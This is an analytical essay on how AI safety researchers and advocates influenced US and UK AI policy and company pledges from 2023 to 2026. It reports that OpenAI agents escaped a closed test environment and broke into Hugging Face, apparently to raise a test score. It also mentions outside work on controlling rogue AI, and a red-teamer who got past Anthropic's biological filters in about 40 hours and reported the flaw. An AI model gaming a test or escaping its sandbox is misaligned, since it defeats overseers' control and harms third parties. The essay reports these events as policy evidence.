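The people Politico named rejected the criticism. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said it had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, and that money didn't motivate it or the groups it funded. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme didn't pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. But Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy offered to consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although the document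 also welcomed "ideological diversity". Heinrich's and Blumenthal's offices said the senators made their own decisions. Young's office said its fellow, who worked on biosecurity, had little to do with AI.

Outside money was also common in Washington. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters 2022) describes how the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro 2023) reports that five big technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. That sum covers lobbying on every subject, so it isn't a fair comparison with the $3 million for fellows, but the fellows were clearly not the only people whose backers had an interest in AI policy.

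Advocates of licensing, for example, had access to lawmakers but didn't get a law. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, emailed a detailed plan to require developers of advanced AI to get a licence, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, also recommended licensing, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included the idea in a legislative framework. After hearing Alstott and others testify that September, Senator Mitt Romney said they had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", but Congress never created a licensing system.

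They had more success with the executive order. Matheny told an internal RAND meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and a key executive action expected the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Cruz wrote in his letter that Matheny had "openly admitted" that RAND helped draft the order. That is a stronger claim than "informed", and a RAND spokesperson said the organisation had contributed initial recommendations for some provisions. But the letter also cites a later Politico report that Alstott and his colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, mainly for section 4.

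Cruz adds that the order contains all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate panel on 19 September. This is weaker evidence of Alstott's influence than it seems, because he testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order. If he was already helping to draft it, he may have recommended what he knew it would contain. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring for work on AI and biosecurity. Its spokesman said the money had no bearing on its recommendations about long-term AI dangers, and that strict rules stop funders from influencing its analysis.

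Taken together, this is reasonable evidence that RAND influenced the content of section 4, but weak evidence that it caused Biden to issue an order, since a White House that accepts drafts for an order has probably already decided to issue one.

The community also had people in the White House before 2023. Matheny arrived in March 2021 and brought in Ben Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The article acknowledges that his connections don't prove his former employer or its donors were directing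 him, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

Buchanan helped to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, but the government didn't push for safety testing until two years after he arrived. Access to government hadn't changed much, so it can't explain the sudden change in 2023. ChatGPT and the public attention that followed are more likely explanations, which fits the view that researchers only supply the ideas.

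### The reversal

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, and signed a replacement called "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" three days later. In February, the international meetings that had begun with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley continued in Paris with the AI Action Summit. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, considers the change of name the best illustration of the wider shift, and quotes Vice President JD Vance telling the Paris audience, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety."

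In 2025 the US AI Safety Institute also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It kept testing models, but it described its work as measuring the "demonstrable risks" of advanced AI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. That phrase leaves less room for dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated, which had worried many researchers most.

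In an April 2024 paper, which Cruz quotes against them, RAND staff warned that a new president could overturn the order and urged Congress to consider more permanent legislation. Executive orders are quick to adopt and to revoke because either step needs only the president's signature.

The community's visible role may also have made the order easier to attack. Four months before the revocation, Cruz named RAND, Open Philanthropy and Horizon in his letter and linked the order to "powerful and established AI companies". But his main charge was that Democrats wanted to control what Americans could read and say, so he would probably have opposed the order even if RAND had not been involved.

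American policy reversed even though the AI safety community was larger than in 2023 and was making many of the same proposals. Horizon, for example, received $11.8 million in 2023, about four times its original grant, from another charity run by Open Philanthropy's main donors. It later placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices. By November 2024 there were ten government institutes along British lines, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*.

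So having organised researchers with a ready proposal isn't enough to make a government adopt it. Supporters of the supply view might go further and argue that if the same people with the same ideas succeeded under one president and failed under the next, then the president, not the researchers, made the difference in 2023 too.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a policy can need both a willing government and a workable proposal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government adopts testing rules only if both are present. The chance that the government is willing is 80% in 2023 and 10% in 2025. The chance that a workable proposal exists is 90% with the research community and 30% without it.

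| Year | Chance of adoption with the community | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 72% | 24% |
| 2025 | 9% | 3% |

Adoption becomes far less likely in 2025, although the researchers are just as good at their jobs. They triple the chance of adoption in both years, so their absence would have mattered most in 2023, when the government was willing. The reversal shows that the chance of adoption fell, but not how much the researchers affected it. To learn that, we would need to look at governments that wanted to act on AI but had few safety researchers to advise them. China in 2023 comes close, and it adopted pre-release testing with quite different content.

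The retreat was also far from universal. California and New York enacted AI safety laws later in 2025, and the European Union, which had adopted its AI Act in 2024, began applying the act's rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. Advocates who had lost the White House's support could still find legislatures willing to act, which is a reason not to judge political will everywhere by one president's views.

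### What researchers can do when governments lose interest

In November 2025, Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, offered several possible reasons why governments had stepped back. Governments had changed, other priorities seemed more urgent, and countries felt more competitive about AI. None of these has much to do with the quality of safety researchers' arguments. She thought political interest would inevitably rise and fall, and suggested three ways policy researchers could respond.

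AI safety researchers could try to raise political interest by making better arguments to officials or the public. This assumes that important people would care more if they knew more, which Whittlestone considers reasonable up to a point.

They could also accept the current level of interest and look for proposals that both reduce the risks and serve something else politicians want. She mentions technologies that defend against AI-related dangers, better government monitoring of what AI can do, and preparation for crises such as a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks. She insists that the proposals must really serve both aims, and warns against promoting safety policy under false pretences.

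Many people in effective altruism support limits on selling advanced chips to China, and so do legislators who simply want to beat China. In August 2025, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying such chips. His office didn't answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. The two groups' shared support makes such a bill possible, but the bill is nearly useless as evidence of influence because Banks had his own reasons to want it.

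Finally, researchers could prepare for government interest to return. Whittlestone expected that a startling new capability or a prominent failure might revive it, and wanted blueprints for regulation ready by then. Preparing this way fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, and it means keeping proposals usable through years when no official wants them.

Some American proposals survived in this way. When Trump signed a new order on AI security on 2 June 2026, the Office of Senator Warner (2026) called it a "rehash" of ideas, including some from Biden's order. Mark Warner, a Democrat, had an obvious motive for saying so. But Cruz, who had attacked RAND's work on section 4, responded by urging Congress to "address catastrophic risk", according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*.

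### Two institutes

Britain and the United States set up their AI safety institutes at about the same time to do much the same work. Both countries then changed governments, and the British institute fared much better after the change than the American one.

Sunak lost the July 2024 general election, but the new Labour government kept the institute, which is now called the AI Security Institute. It began with £100 million and hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, including at least three advanced models that were not yet public.

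The American institute has had several leaders and been renamed twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since.

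The institute has also stopped publishing its findings, though it released an evaluation of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek as recently as 1 May. In a letter published on 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, raised reports that the institute had orders to stop publishing, and asked the White House to let it publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He noted that Trump's June order had given classified testing of models' cyber abilities to the Treasury and two security agencies. He defended the institute partly on the grounds that it had exposed weaknesses in Chinese models, the kind of argument Whittlestone had recommended looking for.

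Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials at the institute have recently had to report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that three of the institute's senior staff would move to the White House. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think being close to the president could bring the institute more attention and money.

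Haas's theory doesn't explain the difference very well, because both institutes gave experts posts inside government. Money probably helped the British institute, since a large staff with a record of testing is harder to abandon. National interest may have mattered more. The most powerful AI companies are largely American, so Britain has little legal control over them, and officials there saw expertise in testing as a way to gain some influence. An American president can influence those companies without an institute, and Trump had promised to help them beat China.

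The British institute has survived, but its power is limited. No law requires companies to cooperate with it, and it often keeps its results private, citing security and the companies' intellectual property. When TIME profiled it in January 2025, it had not yet proved that its tests made any AI system safer.

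## Whether incidents or advocates moved companies and governments in 2026

Whittlestone had thought a prominent failure might revive governments' interest in AI safety. One occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get a better score on the test. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July. Ten weeks later, six companies signed a safety pledge with President Trump, who had revoked Biden's order.

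AI safety advocates published letters, reports and essays throughout those ten weeks, and some of their requests predated the breach. This makes it harder to conclude that the breach caused the pledge.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Main author | Older material it used or resembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act and an amended FRONTIER Act, both in the House | Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte | An earlier FRONTIER Act |
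| 28 July | "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from AI company employees | Unnamed, with support from two nonprofits | Anthropic's warning in June |
| 26 August | Investigation of the breach | METR and Redwood Research | METR's tests of autonomous AI since 2023 |
| 12 September | "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay | Dario Amodei | METR's call for outside checks, Hassabis's July proposal |
| 29 September | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Mark Zuckerberg, with help from Jensen Huang and officials | Ordinary corporate auditing |
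| 4 December | Dumfries House Principles | Ditchley Foundation | None known |

### Proposals older than the breach

In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed that the United States create a body to test the most advanced models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, and wanted industry to fund it and the government to supervise it. The timestamp encoded in the identification number of his X post is 14 July, a week before OpenAI's disclosure, so the proposal was not a response to it.

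His essay prompted talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry standards body, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, a CNN report. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* also reported that the talks preceded the September debate about slowing AI down, though they may still have begun after the breach. By late September the companies had approached former White House adviser Sriram Krishnan to run the body, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

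American officials were also paying attention before the July breach, at least where national security was concerned. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes two months in which the Trump administration restricted and selectively released advanced models. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls.

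Still, the breach changed some minds that warnings had not. OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months earlier, according to a New York Times report cited in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. After the breach, Sam Altman called it the first he had experienced "viscerally" and said that the world might have to pace AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman had reasons to sound contrite in public. But he had heard arguments about AI risk for a decade, and if they alone could have produced this reaction, they probably would have done so sooner.

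### Two bills and a letter

The first bills came two days after the breach was disclosed. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, cited the breach in his press release for the AI Kill Switch Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act, so at least one of the bills existed in some form before anyone knew of the breach. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), the act would require advanced AI companies to embed outside evaluators in their development work. That resembles METR's 2023 call for outside checks but goes further, because embedded evaluators would see a model while the company is still building it.

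The employees' letter followed on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 when Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, described it in early August. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

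The blogger thezvi reprints the full letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and it never mentions Hugging Face. The signatories worried that AI systems might soon do AI research themselves, faster than people could understand or control the results. Anthropic had made much the same argument in June, and had also said that the world lacked tools for pacing. If the breach had prompted the letter, the letter would probably have mentioned it, because it illustrated the danger so well. The argument therefore probably predates the breach. The breach may have done more to attract signatures, or to persuade managers that signing was acceptable.

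The people who wrote the letter are unnamed, but two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave organisational support. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, saying that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The signatories made no threats, though so many specialists at rival companies would have considerable bargaining power if they did.

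In August, METR published a 91-page investigation of the breach with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that might turn against their developers. The report came too late to influence the bills or the letter. But without outside investigators, the public would have had to rely on accounts from the companies involved, one of which had a strong incentive to play the breach down. METR could do this work at short notice because it had been studying autonomous AI for years, much as NASA could assemble its report on ozone because atmospheric scientists already had the data.

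### Amodei's essay

On 8 September, by the date in Kim, in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report, sets out his plan:

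1. Companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, beginning with bans on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman said that OpenAI would follow. These are safety commitments, and their content came from within the research community if Anthropic's founders count as part of it. Three days later, Politico reported that OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, which would require embedded evaluators.

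Amodei may also have had a commercial motive. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* quotes the analyst Carolina Milanesi as saying that "the lab that sells itself on safety has to say something". TheWrap also suggests that a call to slow down helped to lower investors' expectations. A commercial motive could explain why he published that week, but not why he chose embedded evaluators, who could discover something embarrassing just before the sale.

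Other companies were less enthusiastic. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, which is much smaller than the leading American AI companies, accused them of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Trump said people were "bringing up things that won't happen", but two weeks later he signed a different safety pledge from Amodei's.

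### The pledge that Zuckerberg wrote

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, began at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation there between Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson. They discussed concerns over AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg then consulted NVIDIA head Jensen Huang and sent other executives a draft before they met Trump on 29 September.

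Politico confirmed this account with five people, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). The sources are anonymous and Meta declined to comment, but two newsrooms reported the same story.

Johnson may deserve some of the credit. On 13 September he had told CNN that the AI leaders should meet immediately and work out standards with the government. But Zuckerberg had reportedly called Trump that summer to advise against an industry standards body. Meta's position was that each company should take responsibility for its own products.

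That position is in the pledge. The text, as Republic World quotes it, declares that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company promises to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
- have an internal team check that these controls work
- have an outside auditor or evaluator check them too
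- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing all this

Some of this could have come from METR's outline, particularly the attention to dangerous capabilities and the outside evaluator. Researchers also used the word "alignment" long before politicians did. But the four layers also look like ordinary corporate compliance. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook, now Meta, to create an independent privacy committee on its board and submit to an outside assessor. Zuckerberg had worked under that arrangement for years, so he had little need for an AI safety researcher to suggest a similar one.

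One clause does look like a response to the breach. In it, companies promise to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which would be a surprising promise in a pledge from before July.

The pledge leaves out most of what advocates asked for that summer. It has no thresholds, no duty to halt, no common standards body, and no employee-like access for evaluators. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to update their standards. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch.

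This is the strongest case for the interest view in 2026. An executive who opposed a joint regulator wrote a milder alternative, and a president who opposed legislation accepted it. Duball calls the pledge a stopgap until there is a federal law. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as in many ways a positive step, as we might expect if it placed few burdens on companies. However, companies would not have needed even a mild alternative unless someone or something had made them fear regulation.

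The pledge became a little firmer in December, when the White House's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The companies are due to have internal teams and outside evaluators in place by 31 December, and the controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. Nobody has said what happens to a company that misses a deadline.

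### What a different drafter wrote

The Dumfries House Principles show what companies will sign when the drafter comes from neither the AI safety community nor the industry. King Charles invited AI leaders and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, and about two months of negotiation followed. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that holds conferences on British-American relations, drafted the text. Microsoft signed it, as did Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, which had also signed the White House pledge.

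The ten principles cover the environment, fairness and human dignity. Developers are to make AI "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keep it under human control. The promise of human control addresses the fear behind the employees' letter, but it is too general to require any particular test, audit or safeguard.

Comparing the two pledges suggests that a pledge's content depends heavily on who drafts it. Four companies accepted both within about ten weeks, so differences in what companies wanted can't explain why one requires outside auditors and the other refers to fairness and human dignity. A company that has decided to be seen signing something may accept any reasonable text it is offered. Companies might therefore have accepted quite different earlier commitments from a different author, which supports the claim that researchers caused the content of those commitments.

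The comparison is imperfect because kings and presidents gather people for different purposes. Charles said in a speech that he wanted "humanity, as part of nature" to remain sacred, and a schedule of audits would have been out of place. Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ many people from the safety community, so some of them may also have advised the drafters or attended the meeting.

The Dumfries pledge is weak evidence against the view that advocates cause companies to adopt commitments, because companies signed it even though no AI safety organisation is known to have written or proposed it. But the companies' own staff had been warning of catastrophe on television that year, and in a calmer year the companies might have ignored the king's invitation to discuss AI.

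### Did effective altruists plan the campaign?

In October, The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, claimed to have found "evidence of a premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win support for a government-mandated slowdown. It said they had used the breach, the letter and Coxon's resignation to gain influence over the debate. More powerful people made similar accusations. In September, Huang signalled that he thought the warnings were part of a coordinated campaign. Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* called the warnings a "blitz campaign" and predicted they would end in a cartel.

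The Review offers three kinds of evidence: personal ties, money and timing. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, started an effective altruism society as a student. Redwood's donors include Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, and Encode has received money from the Future of Life Institute. The evidence from timing is that each event closely followed the last.

Several details are wrong or mean less than they seem to:

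- The Review says that 1,300 employees signed the letter on 28 July and that they called on the government to slow AI down. There were 1,134 signatures that day, and the signatories asked for tools that would make slowing down possible.
- It connects Page Hedley of Guidelight to Sam Bankman-Fried's money through Longview Philanthropy, where Hedley was a director from 2024 to 2025. Bankman-Fried's fund had dissolved in 2022.
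- It links Hedley's colleague Steven Adler to the network through the Roots of Progress Institute. That institute promotes technological progress, so it is an unlikely front for people who want less of it.
- It notes that Anthropic ranks first among Obernolte's campaign contributors and second among Lieu's. Federal law bars companies from giving to candidates directly, so this money must have come from staff or a political action committee. Lieu and Obernolte also led the House's task force on AI in 2024, which would explain both why people at an AI company gave them money and why they had bills to introduce.

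The Review's argument about Coxon's resignation is stronger. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted about it. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three people reposted him within 15 minutes. One was Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, which had supported the July letter. All three had almost certainly known about the post in advance. So some advocates did coordinate, at least on publicity for the resignation, and Encode was involved in two of the events.

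That falls far short of showing that a network planned the whole summer. The article quotes no message, draft or participant describing such a plan, and it includes no reply from anyone it names.

Ties to effective altruism are weak evidence of a coordinated plan. The Review names three people who wrote the METR and Redwood investigation and finds ties for all of them. If 90% of the people qualified to investigate rogue AI agents have such ties, and METR and Redwood chose these three purely for their expertise, the chance that all three would have ties is 0.9³, or about 73%. Even if a coordinated plan made that outcome certain, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.4, enough to raise a 50% belief in the plan to 58%. The 90% is invented, but the real figure is probably high, because few people studied this subject before 2023 and effective altruists paid for much of the work.

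Timing is similarly weak evidence. If safety groups published a major letter, report or proposal once a fortnight on average, at random moments regardless of the news, the chance that at least one would appear in the week after any given incident would be 1 − e<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 39%. The events of 2026 weren't random, since Lieu said he was responding to the breach and METR could hardly have investigated it beforehand. But people who react to the same event will act at about the same time even if they haven't spoken to each other.

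"Premeditated" is also a strange description of a campaign that depended on an accident at OpenAI. At most, effective altruists had prepared to use an incident if one happened, which Whittlestone had publicly recommended in 2025. Nobody suggests that they arranged the breach. Kingdon would expect any competent group with a proposal to prepare in the same way. Zuckerberg, for example, had a draft ready before the White House lunch.

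The alleged conspirators also disagreed publicly about tactics. Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read among effective altruists, argued against telling AI company employees to quit and raise the alarm even if their rivals kept going. thezvi replied in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that such resignations obviously work. Coxon's resignation was of this kind. A small group could still have planned it while others disapproved, but "the network" can't have had a single plan if its best-known writers disagreed about a central part of it.

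### An incident, a campaign, or both

On the incident-led explanation, companies and governments acted because AI agents did something alarming in the real world. Anthropic's June warning helps here, because it shows what advocates achieved without an incident. It attracted attention, but no company or government adopted a slowdown plan in the six weeks before the disclosure. After the breach, two bills appeared in two days. (Six weeks is a short trial, and Hassabis did get talks on a standards body started with nothing but an essay.)

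The advocate-led explanation starts from the fact that the breach's significance was not obvious. Hugging Face detected and contained it without help, and officials could have treated it as one of the many computer break-ins of 2026. Advocates presented it as an early sign that people might lose control of AI. METR and Redwood supplied the technical detail, and Coxon made the argument on television. Twenty-seven members of Congress reposted his thread.

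Incidents and advocates together seem a more plausible explanation than either alone. The breach opened a policy window, and advocates had proposals ready. This fits the FRONTIER Act, which existed before the breach, and Anthropic and OpenAI's promises to let in outside evaluators. But it is the kind of explanation Cairney warned about, because almost any busy year could be made to fit it, so we should ask what it rules out.

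That account should rule out a window in which ready proposals lose to one that somebody has just written, but that is roughly what happened at the White House. Proposals for a standards body and embedded evaluators were available and had the support of three leading companies, but Trump signed a page that Zuckerberg had drafted within days. So advocates and the breach together probably explain why there was a pledge in September 2026, but only part of its content. In 2023 it was closer to the reverse. Researchers wrote much of the content of the early commitments, while summits and politicians set many of the dates.

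Private records could show how much the breach and the advocates each contributed. The editing history of the employees' letter would be the most useful. If the organisers were already collecting signatures in June, the breach at most sped them up, but if they first drafted the letter on 22 July, the breach was a necessary cause. Comparing the FRONTIER Act before and after its July amendment would show whether embedded evaluators were a response to the breach or an older idea. Zuckerberg's first draft would show whether the clause about hacking came from him, from officials, or from Anthropic and OpenAI during the negotiations.

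Comparing Meta with OpenAI is a rougher test. Meta's executives read the same news as OpenAI's, and Meta's chief scientist signed the same letter, but Zuckerberg rejected joint standards. Both companies were exposed to the same incident and advocates, so something else must explain the difference, such as what each company sells or what its leader already believed.

### What the new Congress may do

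Democrats won the November elections and will control both houses of the Congress that convenes in January 2027. Unpassed bills from the old Congress lapse, so members would have to reintroduce the kill switch and FRONTIER proposals.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, puts the Democrats at 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 250 of 435 House seats. Even if they all agreed, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Trump opposes binding rules and could veto a bill. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so the Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives.

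Wiblin doubts that Congress could override a veto of strong rules at today's level of concern, so he looks for other steps Congress could take. Both parties might accept narrow measures such as whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reports and better security against theft of model weights. Congress could also fund the American AI testing institute through a spending bill that Trump would find hard to reject. The Senate could delay nominees, and both houses could question AI company staff under oath.

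Other people are also offering Congress proposals. On 4 December, Bill Gates published a seven-point plan that includes a separate AI regulator, a few days after Anthropic and OpenAI made new statements. In November, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the White House task force asking for strong security standards for autonomous agents. Their letter was about cyberattacks on infrastructure, which suggests that the breach left some legislators more worried about hacking than about losing control of AI.

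Wiblin thinks the accidental Hugging Face breach and Coxon's resignation did more to build support in Congress than anything else, including the years of research and lobbying by the AI safety community, to which he belongs. He also thinks overriding a veto would probably take another demonstration at least as shocking.

He therefore wants people to write good bills now, while there is time to think. But he expects the politics to be very different after a worse incident. Until now, advocates have mostly tried to improve safety while interfering with companies as little as possible. An angry public might want interference for its own sake, and many of the legislators involved would know little about AI. Wiblin guesses that even well-informed groups would then unite behind a demand to "ban superintelligence", which is much simpler than a policy with capability thresholds and would restrict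 companies much more.

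## Whether commitments hold when keeping them is costly

Whether a company keeps a safety commitment once it becomes expensive is evidence of why the company adopted it. Leaders who adopted it because they fear what AI might do still have a reason to keep it, while those who wanted to impress legislators have much less reason, especially once the legislators lose interest.

We learn more about a company's sincerity when it keeps a costly promise than when it drops one, because a sincere company may also drop a rule it has come to think is bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company that adopted a promise from conviction has a 60% chance of keeping it when doing so is very costly, while a company that adopted it for appearance has a 10% chance. If we start out 50% confident that a company acted from conviction, our confidence should rise to 86% if it keeps the promise and fall only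 to 31% if it drops it.

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for promises that cost nothing to make and that nobody expects the speaker to honour. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) suggests that AI companies could make their plans more credible by posting bonds that they would forfeit if they reached a declared trigger and failed to act. Mengesha also expects companies to resist precise triggers, because flexibility is valuable when rivals are close.

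### Sixteen companies and eight promises

Wang and colleagues tried to measure how far companies had kept the 2023 White House commitments. They used the pledge's wording to break its eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for answers in what the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised, so leaks and news reports didn't count.

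The average score was 53%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only in July 2024, a year after the first seven companies. The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. On six of the eight promises, at least one company got full marks.

Companies scored lowest on protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft, with an average of 17%. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored any points, and the other eleven companies scored zero.

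The interest view predicts this result, because good security is expensive and customers can't see it, whereas a bug bounty is fairly cheap and makes good publicity. But a company that guards its weights well has a reason not to publish how. Wang and colleagues add that some signatories largely don't develop models, so they may have had few weights to guard. And only one of the eight promises was about public reporting, so a company could have kept the other seven without telling anyone.

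The scores also don't show how much the pledge changed what companies did, because nobody scored the companies before they signed it. OpenAI had asked outside experts to test GPT-4 months before signing, and it would presumably have kept using outside testers without the White House pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories of future pledges publish a report after six months, partly so that outsiders can see whether the pledge led them to do anything new.

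### Promises that are hard to break

The December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues graded what companies say they will do, not what they have done. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. Median scores were low on all four, between 16% and 21%.

On the last task, governance, a company that combined the best practices of all twelve companies would have scored 75%, against a median of 20%. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Other industries have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, so companies can't blame the gap on the science being new.

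Every company scored below 25% on specifying how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who would make the final decision. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification when they revised their policies.

Judging companies by how many commitments they have abandoned is misleading, because vague promises are hard to break and the companies with the most precise policies have the most to abandon. Anthropic had the highest score of the twelve, so it is unsurprising that it also made the year's most prominent retreat.

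California's law may reward vagueness, so a company might also promise less under it than elsewhere. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with the law while keeping its responsible scaling policy.

### What Anthropic's policy changed

Keeping to its policy became a burden for Anthropic in May 2025. By then the company could no longer make a good case that its models wouldn't help a novice make a biological weapon, so it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards it had promised.

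In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring their restrictions) without something like the policy. Anthropic's researchers built filters called Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy pressured them to.

Building the filters was only part of the work. Engineers had to fit them into the systems customers used and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to answer customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partners who offered the models on other platforms ran the same filters. Many of these people had other work and their own opinions about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a public goal, and Anthropic's responsible scaling officer met with the teams to keep them working towards it.

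The best evidence that a written commitment changed a company's conduct at some cost is Karnofsky's account of filters that sometimes block paying customers. A company is unlikely to add such filters for commercial reasons. Karnofsky has an interest in crediting a policy he helped to invent, but he also says he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

A critic who replied to his post doubted the result, and guessed that anyone could jailbreak any model for a particular purpose in about ten hours. Other commenters pointed out that the critic's example involved a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's new protections didn't cover. But one of the people behind that example wrote that they had later got past the biological filters too. This took them about 40 hours, and they reported the weakness, which led to a fix. The filters therefore seem to be an obstacle to a casual user, but a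 much smaller one to a skilled and determined group.

The policy's effects on security were more mixed. It led Anthropic to build up its security staff faster and to limit how much data could leave its systems at a time, which makes it harder to steal something as large as a model's weights. But Karnofsky worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements as a result.

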